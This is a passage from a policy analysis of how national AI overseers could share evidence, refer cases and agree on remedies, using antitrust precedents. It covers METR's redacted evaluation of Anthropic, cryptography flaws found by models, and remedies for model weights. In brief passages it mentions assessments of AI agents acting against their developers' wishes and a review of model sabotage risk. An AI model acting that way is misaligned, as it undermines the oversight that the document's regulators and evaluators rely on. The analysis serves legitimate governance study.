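In October 2026 Anthropic gave a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. The company therefore shows the material to evaluators and lets them publish reasoned conclusions.

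METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) followed on November 5 and examines how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic could redact anything that was not public, but METR could disclose that it had done so and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted material. METR could freely state its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said its aim was "removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers."

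The material was sensitive because a rival could learn a lot from it. METR's description, quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), lists figures on each stage of training, the computing power it used, test scores of unreleased models and forecasts for a future one. Redactions on this scale can be avoided, however. Earlier in the year, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot assessment of the risk that AI agents inside the companies might act against their developers' wishes. METR's report on the pilot, *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), withheld nothing important to its conclusions except where it noted otherwise.

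Redaction can also change what readers believe. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares two versions of a risk report that Anthropic wrote in August. In the public version, Anthropic stated that AI was speeding up research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, which METR read, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two. It thought that estimate more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". Both versions may have been accurate, yet the public one sounded more certain. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

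On November 27, Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, asked Anthropic for the full METR report. The company's head of UK and Ireland refused on December 4, writing that the missing information was highly commercially sensitive but conceding that the redactions make it "hard for others to verify METR's work" (White, 2026). Byrne (2026) replied the same day that there was a case against publication, but that it did not rule out showing the report to the committee in confidence. He asked for a copy by December 11.

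Antitrust waivers rest on the same distinction that Byrne draws. Anthropic's worry about rivals is a good reason not to publish, and there is also a safety argument against publishing, since leaked methods could speed up everyone's research. That worry is a much weaker reason to refuse a reader who must keep the material secret. Still, Anthropic might reasonably ask who on the committee would read the report, where they would keep it and what they could do with it. The EU-UK agreement settles most of these questions for competition authorities, and a request with similar terms would be harder to refuse.

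The AI Office is in a stronger position than the committee because it could demand directly from Anthropic any evidence it needed to check compliance with the AI Act. But it could not then forward that evidence to Byrne, because a parliamentary committee is not a regulatory authority and the UK has no published arrangement under Article 78.

Overseers could adopt one of METR's terms immediately. When they exchange a redacted document, the sender could state what kind of information is missing and whether its conclusion depends on that information, so that the recipient knows when not to rely on the document alone. METR (2026) had already described a developer's redactions in the spring, in its review of an Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by one of Anthropic's models.

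### The cryptography findings

Anthropic's redactions protected a company's interests, but a second case also involved the developers' home government. While testing models they had not yet released, Anthropic and OpenAI each discovered weaknesses in some widely used internet cryptography. They disclosed this on December 5 in a joint statement that both companies published (Anthropic, 2026). According to the companies, the weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and pose no immediate threat to the public. Newer "post-quantum" standards, designed to withstand quantum computers, do not share them.

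Anthropic and OpenAI promptly told the US government about the encryption flaws their models had found and consulted it closely on "what to disclose and when". They mention no other government in their statement. The companies have restricted access to the findings, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026), and have not named the affected algorithms. They also will not publish their methods, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*.

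The secrecy is easy to defend because anyone who learned the method could use it against banks or hospitals that had not yet changed their systems, and a mathematical weakness, unlike a software bug, has no quick patch. But other countries rely on the same cryptography, and the public warnings they received conflicted. On December 2 the National Security Agency (NSA) and two other federal bodies found no immediate and widespread threat. The Rupture Brief recounts that a separate NSA notice the same day called the discoveries "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information". Three days later, according to *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026), American officials and the two companies coordinated their statements to calm the public. A foreign overseer without private information had to guess which notice to believe.

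A waiver would probably not have helped, because the companies would have hesitated to act against the wishes of a government that regulates them, buys from them and was advising them on disclosure. Antitrust's most generous instrument would not have helped either if the government had classified the findings, because the 1994 statute excludes classified information. Washington may have briefed its allies through intelligence channels, but those channels serve only some countries and seldom include an AI overseer.

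An agreement could still require a country to warn foreign overseers about a flaw without revealing how the models found it. The US government did part of this by advising everyone to move to post-quantum standards, which helps defenders and gives little to attackers. A warning to foreign overseers could also include how urgent the change is, which kinds of systems should come first, and when the sender expects to disclose more. A security-cleared official in each country could receive the warning, and the country could then start replacing its most exposed systems.

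## Letting one authority take the lead

An authority that cannot get evidence from abroad may be able to hand over the case instead. Under positive comity, it asks another authority to act against conduct on that authority's territory. The requested authority then investigates using its own powers and law, and decides what to do. In investigative assistance, by contrast, the authority that asks for help keeps control of the case.

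The idea of positive comity is older than the term, which seems to date from the talks on the 1991 EU-US agreement. In a 1954 treaty, West Germany and the United States each agreed to take whatever measures it thought appropriate, at the other's request, against business practices that harmed trade between them. The OECD's *CLP Report on Positive Comity* (1999) cites a German official who said in 1968 that the clause had achieved little in practice. The OECD has recommended positive comity since 1973.

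### How a request works

Article V of the 1991 agreement sets out a simple procedure:

1. One side believes that anticompetitive conduct on the other's territory is harming its important interests.
2. It asks the other side's authority to act. It describes the conduct and the harm as specifically as it can, and offers any further information it may lawfully provide.
3. The requested authority considers the request and reports its decision. It is free to refuse.
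4. If it investigates, it reports the outcome and, where possible, any major developments along the way.
5. The requesting side may still bring a case of its own.

The OECD suggests that the requesting authority should also name the remedy it wants and say what it plans to do with its own investigation.

The 1991 text did not say when the requesting authority should put its own case on hold. A second agreement, signed in June 1998, did. Under the U.S. Department of Justice's *Agreement Between the Government of the United States of America and the European Communities*, the requesting authority will normally suspend its case if three conditions hold:

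- The conduct does not directly and substantially harm consumers on the requesting side, or it takes place mainly on the other side's territory and is aimed mainly at that territory.
- The requested authority can, and probably will, investigate the harm fully and remedy it.
- The requested authority promises to commit adequate resources, pursue leads that its counterpart suggests, report on progress, and try to obtain a remedy or start proceedings within six months. It must also take its counterpart's views into account before it settles or closes the case.

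If all three conditions hold and an authority still continues its case, it must explain why. It may also suspend a case that meets only some of them. It can later resume a suspended case if it promptly tells the other side and gives its reasons.

The conduct must be illegal where it takes place, because the authority asked to act can apply only its own law. It need not be illegal in the requesting country.

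The 1998 agreement does not cover mergers, because its definition of competition law leaves out the EU's merger regulation and American investigations under the merger filing rules. The OECD notes that the 1991 agreement would in theory still allow a request about a merger. But an authority with a merger deadline can rarely wait for another authority to reply.

Europe wanted the 1998 agreement partly because the United States claimed jurisdiction over foreign conduct that hurt American exporters, even if no American consumer paid more. Karel Van Miert, then the EU's competition commissioner, said that ending this imbalance was one of the main reasons for the negotiations. If American officials referred such cases to the European Commission, it would decide them.

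### The Amadeus case

The first formal request under the 1991 agreement concerned the computer systems that travel agents use to look up fares and book flights. Sabre, which American Airlines largely owned, competed in Europe with Amadeus, which belonged to Lufthansa, Air France and Iberia. In Germany, Amadeus had about 89% of the market and Sabre about 5%.

Sabre complained to the US Justice Department that the three airlines sent it many fares late and withheld some promotional and negotiated fares and certain ticketing functions, all of which they gave to Amadeus. After a preliminary investigation, the department asked the Commission in January 1997 to look into the airlines' conduct in Europe, and sent an outline of its concerns and a summary of its findings. It kept the request secret until April to protect the investigation, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department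 Asks European Communities to Investigate Possible Anticompetitive Conduct* (1997). Joel Klein, the acting head of its antitrust division, said the Commission was best placed to investigate because the conduct had occurred in Europe and any loss of competition mainly hurt European consumers. The department continued its own inquiry into similar conduct in South America.

The Commission took two years to issue formal objections, and it sent them only to Air France. The objections covered a small number of the original allegations (European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the Council and the European Parliament* (2000)). Soon afterwards, Sabre reached agreements with Lufthansa and the Scandinavian airline SAS. That September, Amadeus announced that the Commission's competition staff had found no infringement by Amadeus and intended to close their investigation of the company (Hospitality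 Net's *European Commission Rejects American Airlines / Sabre Complaint Against Amadeus* (1999)).

On July 25, 2000, the European Commission closed the Air France case as well, after Air France agreed to a code of good behavior that offered Sabre terms equivalent to those the airline gave Amadeus. Sabre got better terms from three airlines, but only after three and a half years, and it is hard to tell how much the investigation contributed to the two private agreements.

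In a letter of January 9, 1997, Sabre had also complained directly to the European Commission that Lufthansa was rewarding corporate customers for using electronic tickets that only Amadeus could issue. This complaint relied on an EU code of conduct for reservation systems, not on competition law. According to the *Commission Decision of 20 July 1999* (1999), the Commission issued objections within a year. By December 1998 Sabre's system could issue the tickets, and the Commission later fined Lufthansa a token €10,000. The direct complaint was narrower and the code more specific than competition law, so it could be expected to move faster. Still, an American government request evidently did not get the larger case priority.

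In October 1998, when the Commission had not yet issued objections in the referred case, Sabre suggested changes to referrals to a US Senate subcommittee. It wanted the authorities to agree on a completion date, stay in regular contact and keep the complaining company informed. It also wanted them to gather confidential evidence for each other and share it, and to lend each other staff when resources ran short.

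The Federal Trade Commission (1999) told the subcommittee the following May that the law did not allow it to share evidence or staff in the way Sabre wanted. It accepted most of Sabre's other proposals. In future referrals, it would expect to agree on a target date after about three months, once the European investigators had started work, and to contact them at least every six weeks. It would tell the complaining company about these contacts, but often not what it had learned from them. Klein (1999), in *International Antitrust Enforcement*, promised similar steps for the Justice Department. Both agencies now thought the six-month target too ambitious, because many of their own investigations took longer.

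Klein also acknowledged a problem that better procedure could not fix. The Justice Department always kept the right to resume its own investigation, but it might have referred the matter because it lacked the authority or practical means to pursue it. If the referral produced a disappointing result, the department would probably still lack them. The right to resume a case puts little pressure on the other authority if everyone knows the case would be hopeless.

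### Why authorities so rarely make formal requests

In the eight years after the 1991 agreement, American agencies made one formal referral to the European Commission and received none. The Commission's *Report from the Commission to the Council and the European Parliament* (2002), which covers 2000, still described the Amadeus request as the "first, and so far only" one. No second formal request between the two sides has become public.

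Governments have also shown little interest in reviving the practice. The joint report by the OECD and the International Competition Network does not include encouraging referrals among its four priorities, and the 2026 EU-UK agreement omits positive comity.

One explanation is that informal requests achieve the same result. In the 1990s a group of Parma ham producers limited their output, which raised prices for American buyers. The FTC informally encouraged the Italian competition authority to act and held back its own investigation. The Italian authority found that the quota broke Italian law, and the producers agreed to end it.

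A case against the market research company A.C. Nielsen, which the OECD also describes, is a less clear example. The Justice Department let the Commission take the lead because most of the conduct was in Europe, and closed its own investigation after Nielsen gave the Commission formal undertakings. But nobody had made a request. The two authorities had agreed on who should go first, as authorities with parallel cases often do.

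Informal requests therefore explain part of the record, but they seem to have been rare too. The Federal Trade Commission said in May 1999 that it had not been involved in any new ones in the seven months since the Senate's previous hearing.

A better explanation is that few cases suit positive comity. An export cartel, which raises prices only for foreign buyers, is often legal in its home country, so the authority there has nothing to enforce. When a cartel harms both countries, each wants to impose its own fines. Positive comity therefore works best against conduct that breaks the law where it happens and shuts foreign companies out of the market. But those companies can complain to the local authority themselves, as Sabre did.

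Confidentiality and cost make referrals even less attractive. An authority usually cannot send confidential evidence with its request, so the requested authority may have to collect it again. That authority also has to spend its budget partly for another country's benefit, which the OECD thought would make sense only as part of a long-term exchange of favors.

In 1996 the Commission suggested a much stricter version for the World Trade Organization. A country that refused a request would have had to give reasons that others could challenge, and a lack of resources would apparently not have counted as a valid reason. The Commission later dropped the idea because there was so little experience with voluntary requests.

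### How the European Competition Network allocates cases

Inside the EU, the Commission and the national competition authorities have shared the enforcement of EU competition law since May 2004, when Regulation 1/2003 took effect. They divide the work through the European Competition Network, so they do not have to depend on each other's goodwill. A national authority must tell the Commission about a case before or immediately after its first formal investigative step. If the case should move to another authority, the network normally tries to reassign it within two months.

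Under a European Commission notice, an authority is well placed to take a case if the conduct has substantial effects in its territory and it can both end the whole infringement and gather the evidence. Two or three authorities may act in parallel when one could not end the infringement alone. The Commission is particularly well placed if the conduct affects more than three member states. Once one authority has taken a case, the others may suspend or close theirs for that reason alone.

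The Commission can also take over a case by opening proceedings, which ends national authorities' power to apply EU competition law to it. It must first consult any authority already working on the case. The Commission has said that after the first two months it will normally take over a case only for particular reasons, for instance if authorities are heading for conflicting decisions or one of them is dragging out its case.

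Even this system does not guarantee a single investigation. In November 2020 the Commission opened a case into how Amazon chose which seller's offer to feature on its product pages. The investigation covered the European Economic Area except Italy, where the national authority was already examining similar conduct. Amazon objected to facing two investigations, but the EU courts ruled that it could not challenge the Commission's decision to leave Italy out. The Italian authority fined Amazon €1.13 billion in 2021. A year later the Commission accepted commitments from the company and imposed no fine.

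The network can transfer cases because its members enforce the same law. If the Portuguese authority gives up a case to the German one, the same rules still apply to the conduct. National courts can ask the Court of Justice to interpret that law, and the highest courts generally have to, so one court has the final word on what it means. Authorities in the network can also send each other confidential evidence without the company's consent, and they must not contradict a Commission decision on the same conduct.

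Australia and New Zealand have another way of handling abuses of market power that cross their border. According to the OECD, each extended its ban to cover the other's territory, and their authorities and even courts can operate in both countries. Few other pairs of countries have laws similar enough, or trust each other enough, to do this.

### Testing a referral on frontier AI

The EU has avoided having to allocate frontier AI cases among its members by giving the Commission sole power to enforce the AI Act's rules for providers of general-purpose models. The EU, the United States and China have no common AI law, no common court and no body that could take over a case, so an overseer that wants a foreign counterpart to lead can only ask it to.

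Suppose the AI Office believes that an American developer is careless about containing its agents during internal testing. The office may not be able to act itself, because the AI Act probably does not cover a model that has only been tested internally. It could ask the American side to act, even if the conduct breaks no European law. But the conduct must break a law that the American side can enforce, and the federal testing center enforces none.

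The FTC and California's Attorney General might also have suitable laws. The FTC can act against companies that deceive the public, and since 2006 this power has expressly covered conduct in the United States that harms people abroad. It could use this power against a developer that advertised safeguards it did not use. California's Attorney General can seek penalties under SB 53 from a large developer that does not follow its own published safety framework. In both cases, the AI Office would do better to show that the developer broke a promise than to argue that it fell short of European standards.

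Willingness is a bigger obstacle. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for a review of past FTC investigations to make sure they did not unduly burden AI innovation, and an FTC under the same administration is unlikely to open a new one at the Commission's request. California might be more receptive. The Commission could write to the state's Attorney General without any formal agreement, though the federal government might sue the state if it acted on the request.

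The reverse case is easier. Suppose the US federal testing center found that a model from the French developer Mistral gave dangerous help with cyberattacks. The center cannot order Mistral to do anything, but it could ask the AI Office to act. The AI Office has the powers to follow up if the model is on sale in Europe and advanced enough to count as a systemic risk.

The AI Act would still limit what the office could do for the Americans. It defines systemic risk partly by a significant impact on the EU market, so a danger that existed only in the United States might not qualify. The center should therefore show that Europeans face the same danger, as they often will if the model is available in both markets. Klein made a similar argument about Amadeus when he said European travelers were the main victims.

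The EU could therefore accept many American requests, but the United States could accept few in return, which is a weak basis for exchanging favors. The balance may improve if Congress gives a federal body binding powers over developers.

For now, the most useful referrals may be to authorities outside the developer's home country. If the UK's AI Security Institute found a serious risk in an American model on sale in the EU, it could ask the EU's AI Office to act. Antitrust agreements direct requests to the country where the conduct occurs. An AI agreement could also allow requests to any authority with power over the developer.

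### Should the developer's home country lead?

The developer's home country has the best access to the developer. Most of the staff, computers and records are there, and the country's courts can enforce an order against the company. It may be able to step in before a model leaves the laboratory, while countries that regulate only what reaches their markets have to wait. It can also handle classified evidence that it would not send abroad. In an emergency, a developer with one lead overseer can work on containing the model without first reconciling instructions from several governments.

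But the home government may not want to use that access. It benefits from the developer's taxes, exports and military value, and may be one of the developer's largest customers. It also has the least reason to act when all the victims are foreigners. A developer whose agents cause damage only abroad is much like an export cartel, especially if no law at home forbids what it did. Letting the home country lead would also leave most decisions about frontier AI to the US and Chinese governments.

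European data protection law shows how such a system can work. Since 2018, the authority in the country where a company has its main EU establishment has led most cross-border cases against it. For Meta, that is Ireland. Other national authorities can object to the Irish authority's draft decisions, and a board of all the authorities settles the dispute. In 2021 the Irish authority proposed to fine Meta's WhatsApp €30 million to €50 million, but imposed €225 million after the board intervened. In 2023 it proposed no fine for Meta's transfers of personal data to the United States, but the board ordered one, which came to €1.2 billion.

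The Irish authority applied the same law as its critics and still reached much milder conclusions about a company with its European headquarters in Dublin. The other countries could accept its lead because they could overrule it through a joint board. No such board exists for frontier AI, and neither the United States nor China is likely to agree to one.

Overseers could instead let the home country lead only on the tasks where its access matters most, such as securing evidence and containing a model that is still inside the company. Each country would still decide whether a model is safe enough for its own market. The 1998 agreement's conditions would suit those tasks, with much shorter deadlines. The home overseer would promise adequate staff, a first report within days and a chance for affected countries to comment before it closed the matter. The other overseers would hold off on duplicate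 demands for evidence but keep their power to issue emergency orders.

The AI Office would also have more leverage than the Justice Department had in the Amadeus case. If a referral to American officials stalled, the AI Office could investigate any model on sale in Europe and, if necessary, restrict it there. American officials who wanted to spare a developer that outcome would have a reason to take the request seriously.

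## Agreeing on remedies

Whether authorities divide up a case or pursue it side by side, their remedies apply to the same business. If one authority orders a company to sell a factory and another orders it to keep the factory and supply rivals from it, the company cannot obey both. Authorities therefore try to agree on the remedy, even when each issues its own decision.

Competition authorities use remedies much more often in abuse of dominance cases than in merger cases. *Co-operative Antitrust in Remedy Design* (García Pabón, 2025), a background note for the OECD, reports that authorities attach conditions to about 3.2% of the mergers they review each year and end around a third of their abuse of dominance cases early by accepting commitments from the company.

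### Selling a business or promising to behave

A structural remedy requires a company to give up something it owns, such as a factory, a brand or a patent. After the sale, the new owner has its own reasons to compete, and the authority can mostly stop watching. The remedy can still fail if the buyer is weak. In 2015 the supermarket chain Albertsons had to sell 168 stores before it could buy its rival Safeway. Haggen, a chain with only 18 stores, bought 146 of them and filed for bankruptcy the same year. Authorities therefore usually insist on approving the buyer.

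A behavioral remedy governs what the company does and leaves its property alone. The company might promise to license a technology, supply a competitor or treat all sellers on its website equally. Its interests have not changed, so it still has a reason to do as little as the promise allows. Someone has to check on it for as long as the promise lasts, which can be ten years. Authorities often give this job to a monitoring trustee, an independent firm that the company pays but that reports to the authority.

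### How authorities arrive at one package

Authorities start by comparing their concerns, because they can accept the same solution only if they see roughly the same problem. In 1997, for example, European and American officials discussed how to define the markets affected by the merger of the drinks companies Guinness and Grand Metropolitan. The European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(1998)510* (1998) credits those talks with producing compatible remedies.

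Authorities next work on a draft remedy with the company, which usually makes the first proposal. The company knows its business best, but it also prefers the remedy that costs it least. Authorities therefore ask customers and rivals whether the draft would work, a step known as market testing. García Pabón advises authorities to exchange drafts as early as possible so they can test them together. If the companies have signed confidentiality waivers, officials can also discuss the business details that determine whether a remedy is practical.

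If the remedy involves a sale, the authorities try to approve the same buyer. In 2018 both the European Commission and the US Justice Department accepted the chemical company BASF as the buyer of the seed and pesticide businesses that Bayer had to sell before it could merge with Monsanto. Authorities can also appoint a common monitor, so that the company doesn't have to report twice and every authority gets the same facts.

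The final remedy packages need not match. According to the OECD, the aim is to avoid inconsistent outcomes, and authorities can accept differences that do not contradict one another.

### Cisco and Tandberg

Cisco, an American maker of network equipment, agreed in 2009 to buy Tandberg, a videoconferencing company with headquarters in Oslo and New York. Both sold "telepresence" systems, which use high-definition video to imitate an in-person meeting. Customers mostly supported the deal or did not mind it. But competitors complained that their systems might no longer connect properly with the merged company's, according to Wolters Kluwer's *T-Mobile/Orange and Cisco/Tandberg*.

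Cisco offered to give up ownership of its Telepresence Interoperability Protocol, the technical rules that let its systems communicate with others. EUbusiness reported that the Commission made its approval conditional on this step. The remedy was partly structural, since Cisco gave up an asset, but its purpose was to keep Cisco's products working with those of its rivals. On April 12, 2010, the Commission approved the firm CompetitionRx to oversee the commitments (Cisco, 2010).

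The US Justice Department closed its own review on March 29, the day the Commission announced its approval, and imposed no conditions. The department's *Justice Department Will Not Challenge Cisco's Acquisition of Tandberg* attributes the decision to the fast-changing market and Cisco's commitments to the Commission. The two companies and others in the industry had granted waivers that let the authorities discuss possible remedies. The department thus benefited from the European remedy without going to court, but it had no order of its own to enforce if Cisco broke its commitments.

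### United Technologies and Goodrich

In a larger case, authorities built a joint remedy out of several asset sales. In September 2011 United Technologies (UTC) agreed to buy Goodrich, another American aerospace company, for about $18.4 billion. Only these two companies made significant numbers of the large generators that supply electricity on big airliners. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2012), one or the other had won every contest to supply them for twelve years. Goodrich also made engine controls for companies that competed with UTC's engine business.

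European officials explained their preliminary findings to the companies in April and May 2012. On May 29 the companies offered a draft package, hoping to avoid formal objections. According to a European Commission document, officials found the package incomplete because it did not address fuel nozzles. The American complaint did not list fuel nozzles among the affected markets, so the two authorities' concerns overlapped but were not identical.

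Both authorities acted on July 26, 2012. The Justice Department sued to block the deal and filed a settlement at the same time. The European Commission's *Case No COMP/M.6410* (2012), which approves the deal, carries the same date. The department told the court that it had worked closely with the Commission and obtained "substantially the same remedies". Under the American settlement, UTC had to sell:

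- Goodrich's aircraft electrical power business, with factories in Pitstone, England, and Twinsburg, Ohio
- Goodrich's controls business for small engines, including a factory in West Hartford, Connecticut
- Goodrich's shares in Aero Engine Controls, a joint venture with Rolls-Royce, which Rolls-Royce would buy

UTC had 180 days to complete the sales. The department normally wants faster sales, because a business can lose value while it waits for a new owner. But the settlement let UTC extend the deadline until ten days after a buyer got any approvals it needed from other governments. Without that clause, UTC could have missed the American deadline while waiting for a foreign authority to decide.

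The U.S. Department of Justice's *Joint Status Report* (2012) describes the arrangement that autumn. Goodrich managers ran the businesses separately from UTC until the sales. In August the American court had approved ING Financial Markets to monitor the electrical business and the joint venture shares. The US settlement provided no monitor for engine controls, but ING was already monitoring that business under UTC's commitments to the Commission. One firm therefore monitored all the sales and could speak to the managers without UTC present.

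In October UTC chose the French company Safran to buy the electrical business. Safran needed approval from the United States, the EU and China. UTC chose the American company TransDigm to buy the engine controls business, a sale that needed American and European approval. PYMNTS later reported that the Justice Department had stopped the TransDigm purchase, and UTC sold the business to Triumph Group instead. Even with a common package and a common monitor, each authority kept its own veto over the buyers.

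### Relying on another authority's remedy

Canada's Competition Bureau also reviewed the Goodrich deal and concluded that the merger would reduce competition in Canada, even though the "vast majority" of the companies' customers were elsewhere. But it decided that the American and European remedies were enough, according to Mondaq's *No connection no problem*.

The bureau did the same in 2018, when UTC bought Rockwell Collins. For many aircraft, only these two companies had a certified pneumatic de-icing system. American and European settlements required the companies to sell Rockwell's ice protection business and another that made parts for adjusting an aircraft's tail. Both businesses were mainly in the United States and Mexico, so a Canadian order to sell them would have added little.

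The Competition Bureau's *United Technologies Corporation's acquisition of Rockwell Collins, Inc* states the bureau's policy of relying on a foreign remedy if it fully addresses Canadian concerns. The bureau cleared the merger on the condition that the companies carry out the American settlement, and it could still challenge the merger for a year after completion. In 2020 it again relied on American and European remedies when United Technologies merged with Raytheon (Competition Bureau, 2020).

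Many authorities are open to this approach, but fewer practice it. In the 2019 survey, 76% of the authorities that answered had considered other authorities' remedies in their own cases or, if they never had, said they would. But in merger cases, only 11% frequently coordinated remedies, and 40% never did. The share that never did was 67% in cartel cases and 65% in cases about a single company's conduct. The OECD suggests that cartel cases offer little to coordinate, since they usually end with a ban and a fine based on local sales.

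In the survey, authorities said that no specific legal provisions governed their use of foreign remedies, and that they considered those remedies while analyzing the case. AI overseers could probably do the same without waiting for new laws.

Relying on a foreign remedy works best when the remedy changes the company everywhere. Selling a factory does this, but a promise about conduct may apply only in the jurisdiction that obtained it. García Pabón notes that the remedies Italy, the European Commission and the UK obtained over Amazon's featured offers left other regions unaffected. A Canadian official could have relied on the sale of Rockwell's factories, but not on Amazon's promises to Europeans.

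### Remedies for frontier AI

Most plausible remedies for frontier AI are behavioral, because selling a dangerous model to another company would transfer the danger without reducing it. The table compares the main options.

| Remedy | What the developer does | What an overseer has to check | Can it apply in one country only? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added safeguards | Retrains the model to refuse dangerous requests, or filters requests and answers | Whether the safeguards hold, after every major update | Filters can. Retraining usually affects everyone. |
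| Limited access | Offers the riskiest abilities only to vetted customers | How the developer vets customers, and whether others get in | Yes, though users can disguise their location |
| Outside audits | Lets independent experts inspect its controls | The auditors' independence and access, and whether the developer fixes what they find | The duty can, but the findings are useful everywhere |
| Delayed release | Waits until it has fixed a problem or passed a test | Whether it has met the condition | Yes, if the developer hosts the model |
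| Withdrawal | Switches off access to a model | Whether resellers and cloud services have switched it off too | Yes, if the developer hosts the model |

Suppose the AI Office and the UK's AI Security Institute both find that a model's safeguards against cyberattacks are too easy to bypass. They could compare their results and ask the developer for a single proposal for fixing them. The institute could test the improved safeguards while the developer was still working on them, and the AI Office could then make the developer's commitments binding under the AI Act. The institute has no such power, but the developer could apply the same improvements to the model it sells in Britain.

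A common monitor would suit these remedies because they need lasting supervision. The developer could pay an evaluation firm that both overseers had approved, under a contract requiring the firm to give both the same full report. Like ING in the Goodrich case, the firm should be able to talk to the responsible staff without senior management present. It should also repeat its checks whenever the developer releases a significant update, since an annual audit might describe a model no longer in use.

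Even a well-designed remedy may need separate work in each country. In 2021 the Commission accepted EU-wide pricing commitments from Aspen, the drug maker that Italy had investigated earlier. A later evaluation, cited by García Pabón, found that complying with every member state's regulatory system was slow and complex. AI remedies would have to satisfy fewer regulators, but safeguards that work in English may still need separate tests in other languages.

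### When one country's condition applies everywhere

A frontier AI developer usually trains one model and offers it to customers around the world. If an overseer requires a change to the model itself, such as removing detailed material on dangerous viruses from its training data, the developer can stay in that overseer's market by giving everyone the changed model or by maintaining two versions. A second version requires extra training, testing and security, so the developer will often apply the strictest overseer's condition everywhere.

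The law professor Anu Bradford calls the spread of European rules through global companies the "Brussels effect". The effect depends partly on whether a company can cheaply treat one market differently from the rest. A developer cannot vary the security of its laboratory by market. If the AI Office persuades an American company to contain agents better during testing, people in Australia benefit too.

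Measures around a model are easier to confine to one country than changes to the model itself. In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy. When OpenAI restored the service about four weeks later, it required Italian users to confirm their age and gave people across Europe a form for objecting to the use of their data in training. By then, users everywhere also had a setting that kept their conversations out of training.

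A developer can also leave a market, as Meta did when it withheld some Llama models from the EU. Leaving is more attractive when the market is small, when the condition would make the product worse for customers elsewhere, or when a rival is unlikely to take the lost business. Withholding a model from the whole EU is expensive, but a smaller country that acts alone has less leverage and would gain more from adopting a condition jointly with others.

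Overseers should still not demand worldwide changes just because they can get them. García Pabón cites OECD advice that authorities should impose remedies beyond their borders only when doing so is necessary to correct the harm and consistent with their own laws. If a filter for British accounts would protect British users, the UK has little reason to change what a Brazilian can ask the model. But such a filter will not help if the risk is that someone abroad will use the model to attack British hospitals.

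### Why published weights change the timing

All of this depends on the developer controlling access to the model. Once the developer publishes the weights, anyone can copy them and run the model on their own computers. The developer cannot update those copies, filter their answers or switch them off. People who have the weights can also retrain the model to ignore its safeguards, which often costs very little compared with the original training.

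Model weights are hard to retrieve once they are public. In 2023, Meta offered its first Llama model only to approved researchers, but within about a week someone posted the weights online. Meta sent takedown requests, but copies continued to circulate. In 2025, after South Korea's privacy regulator raised concerns, the Chinese developer DeepSeek suspended new downloads of its chatbot app there for about two months. Koreans could still download the underlying model's weights, which DeepSeek had already published.

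A recall at the AI Office's request would have the same problem. The provider and the websites that host the weights could stop distributing them, which would make the model harder to find, but people would keep the copies they already had. A remedy that depends on controlling the model therefore has to come before the weights are published.

In the UTC-Goodrich merger, American officials required UTC to keep the Goodrich businesses separate until their sale, because they would have been difficult to remove once UTC had absorbed them. An AI overseer could similarly ask a developer to keep a model's weights private during a review and offer access through the developer's own servers. If testers found a serious danger, the developer could still add safeguards or withdraw the model.

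The AI Act can give the AI Office warning before a model is released, because a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model meets, or will meet, the Act's threshold for systemic risk. The duty also covers models with published weights. After being notified, the office could seek commitments on the timing of publication or, in an urgent case, order interim measures.

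Such measures work only if other countries cooperate. When a developer hosts its own model, the strictest country's condition may end up applying everywhere. But the most permissive country can decide the outcome for published weights, because once they are lawfully released there, people anywhere can get them. An agreement to delay publication therefore needs every country with a developer close to the relevant capability, including China, whose companies publish many of the strongest open-weight models.

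### The danger of a shared mistake

When every country adopts the same remedy, any mistake in it affects them all. Suppose one overseer decides that a model must refuse all questions about breaking into computer networks, and the others adopt the condition. Attackers may turn to another model, while security staff in every country lose a tool for finding weaknesses in their own systems. If each country had chosen its own remedy, the others could have seen the first one's mistake and avoided it. Authorities also disagree in good faith about whether a remedy will work, as they did over Microsoft's purchase of the game maker Activision.

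This is a serious objection to copying remedies but a weaker one to coordinating them. Canada checked each foreign remedy against its own concerns before relying on it, and the Justice Department could reject TransDigm even though it had agreed with the Commission on the broader package. Separate remedies would not always contain a mistake either. A developer that serves one model worldwide already spreads its own errors, and an overseer that finds an error may correct it for everyone.

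Authorities can also make a remedy easier to change. When South Korea's competition authority first cleared Korean Air's purchase of Asiana in February 2022, it included a clause that let it revise its conditions in light of other authorities' reviews. In December 2024 it lifted some of those conditions because the EU's remedy had brought a new competitor onto some of the routes. It also cut the domestic routes covered by a structural remedy from 14 to 8 because competition on the other six had changed.

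AI overseers would need to review their conditions much sooner than that. Their joint tests have shown that small differences in method can change a result, so a second institute should repeat the decisive test before several countries adopt a condition that alters the model. In an emergency, they could impose the condition first and repeat the test afterwards, but the condition would expire after a few months unless each overseer renewed it.

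## When authorities reach opposite decisions

Authorities that notify, consult and share evidence with each other can still disagree about whether to allow a merger. They disagreed over mergers involving Boeing in 1997, General Electric in 2001 and Microsoft in 2023, and each time the strictest authority determined the outcome.

### Boeing and McDonnell Douglas

On December 14, 1996, Boeing agreed to buy McDonnell Douglas, another American aircraft maker, for about $14 billion. The only other maker of large passenger jets was Airbus, a consortium of German, French, British and Spanish manufacturers. The US FTC reviewed the deal, and the European Commission opened an in-depth investigation on March 19, 1997.

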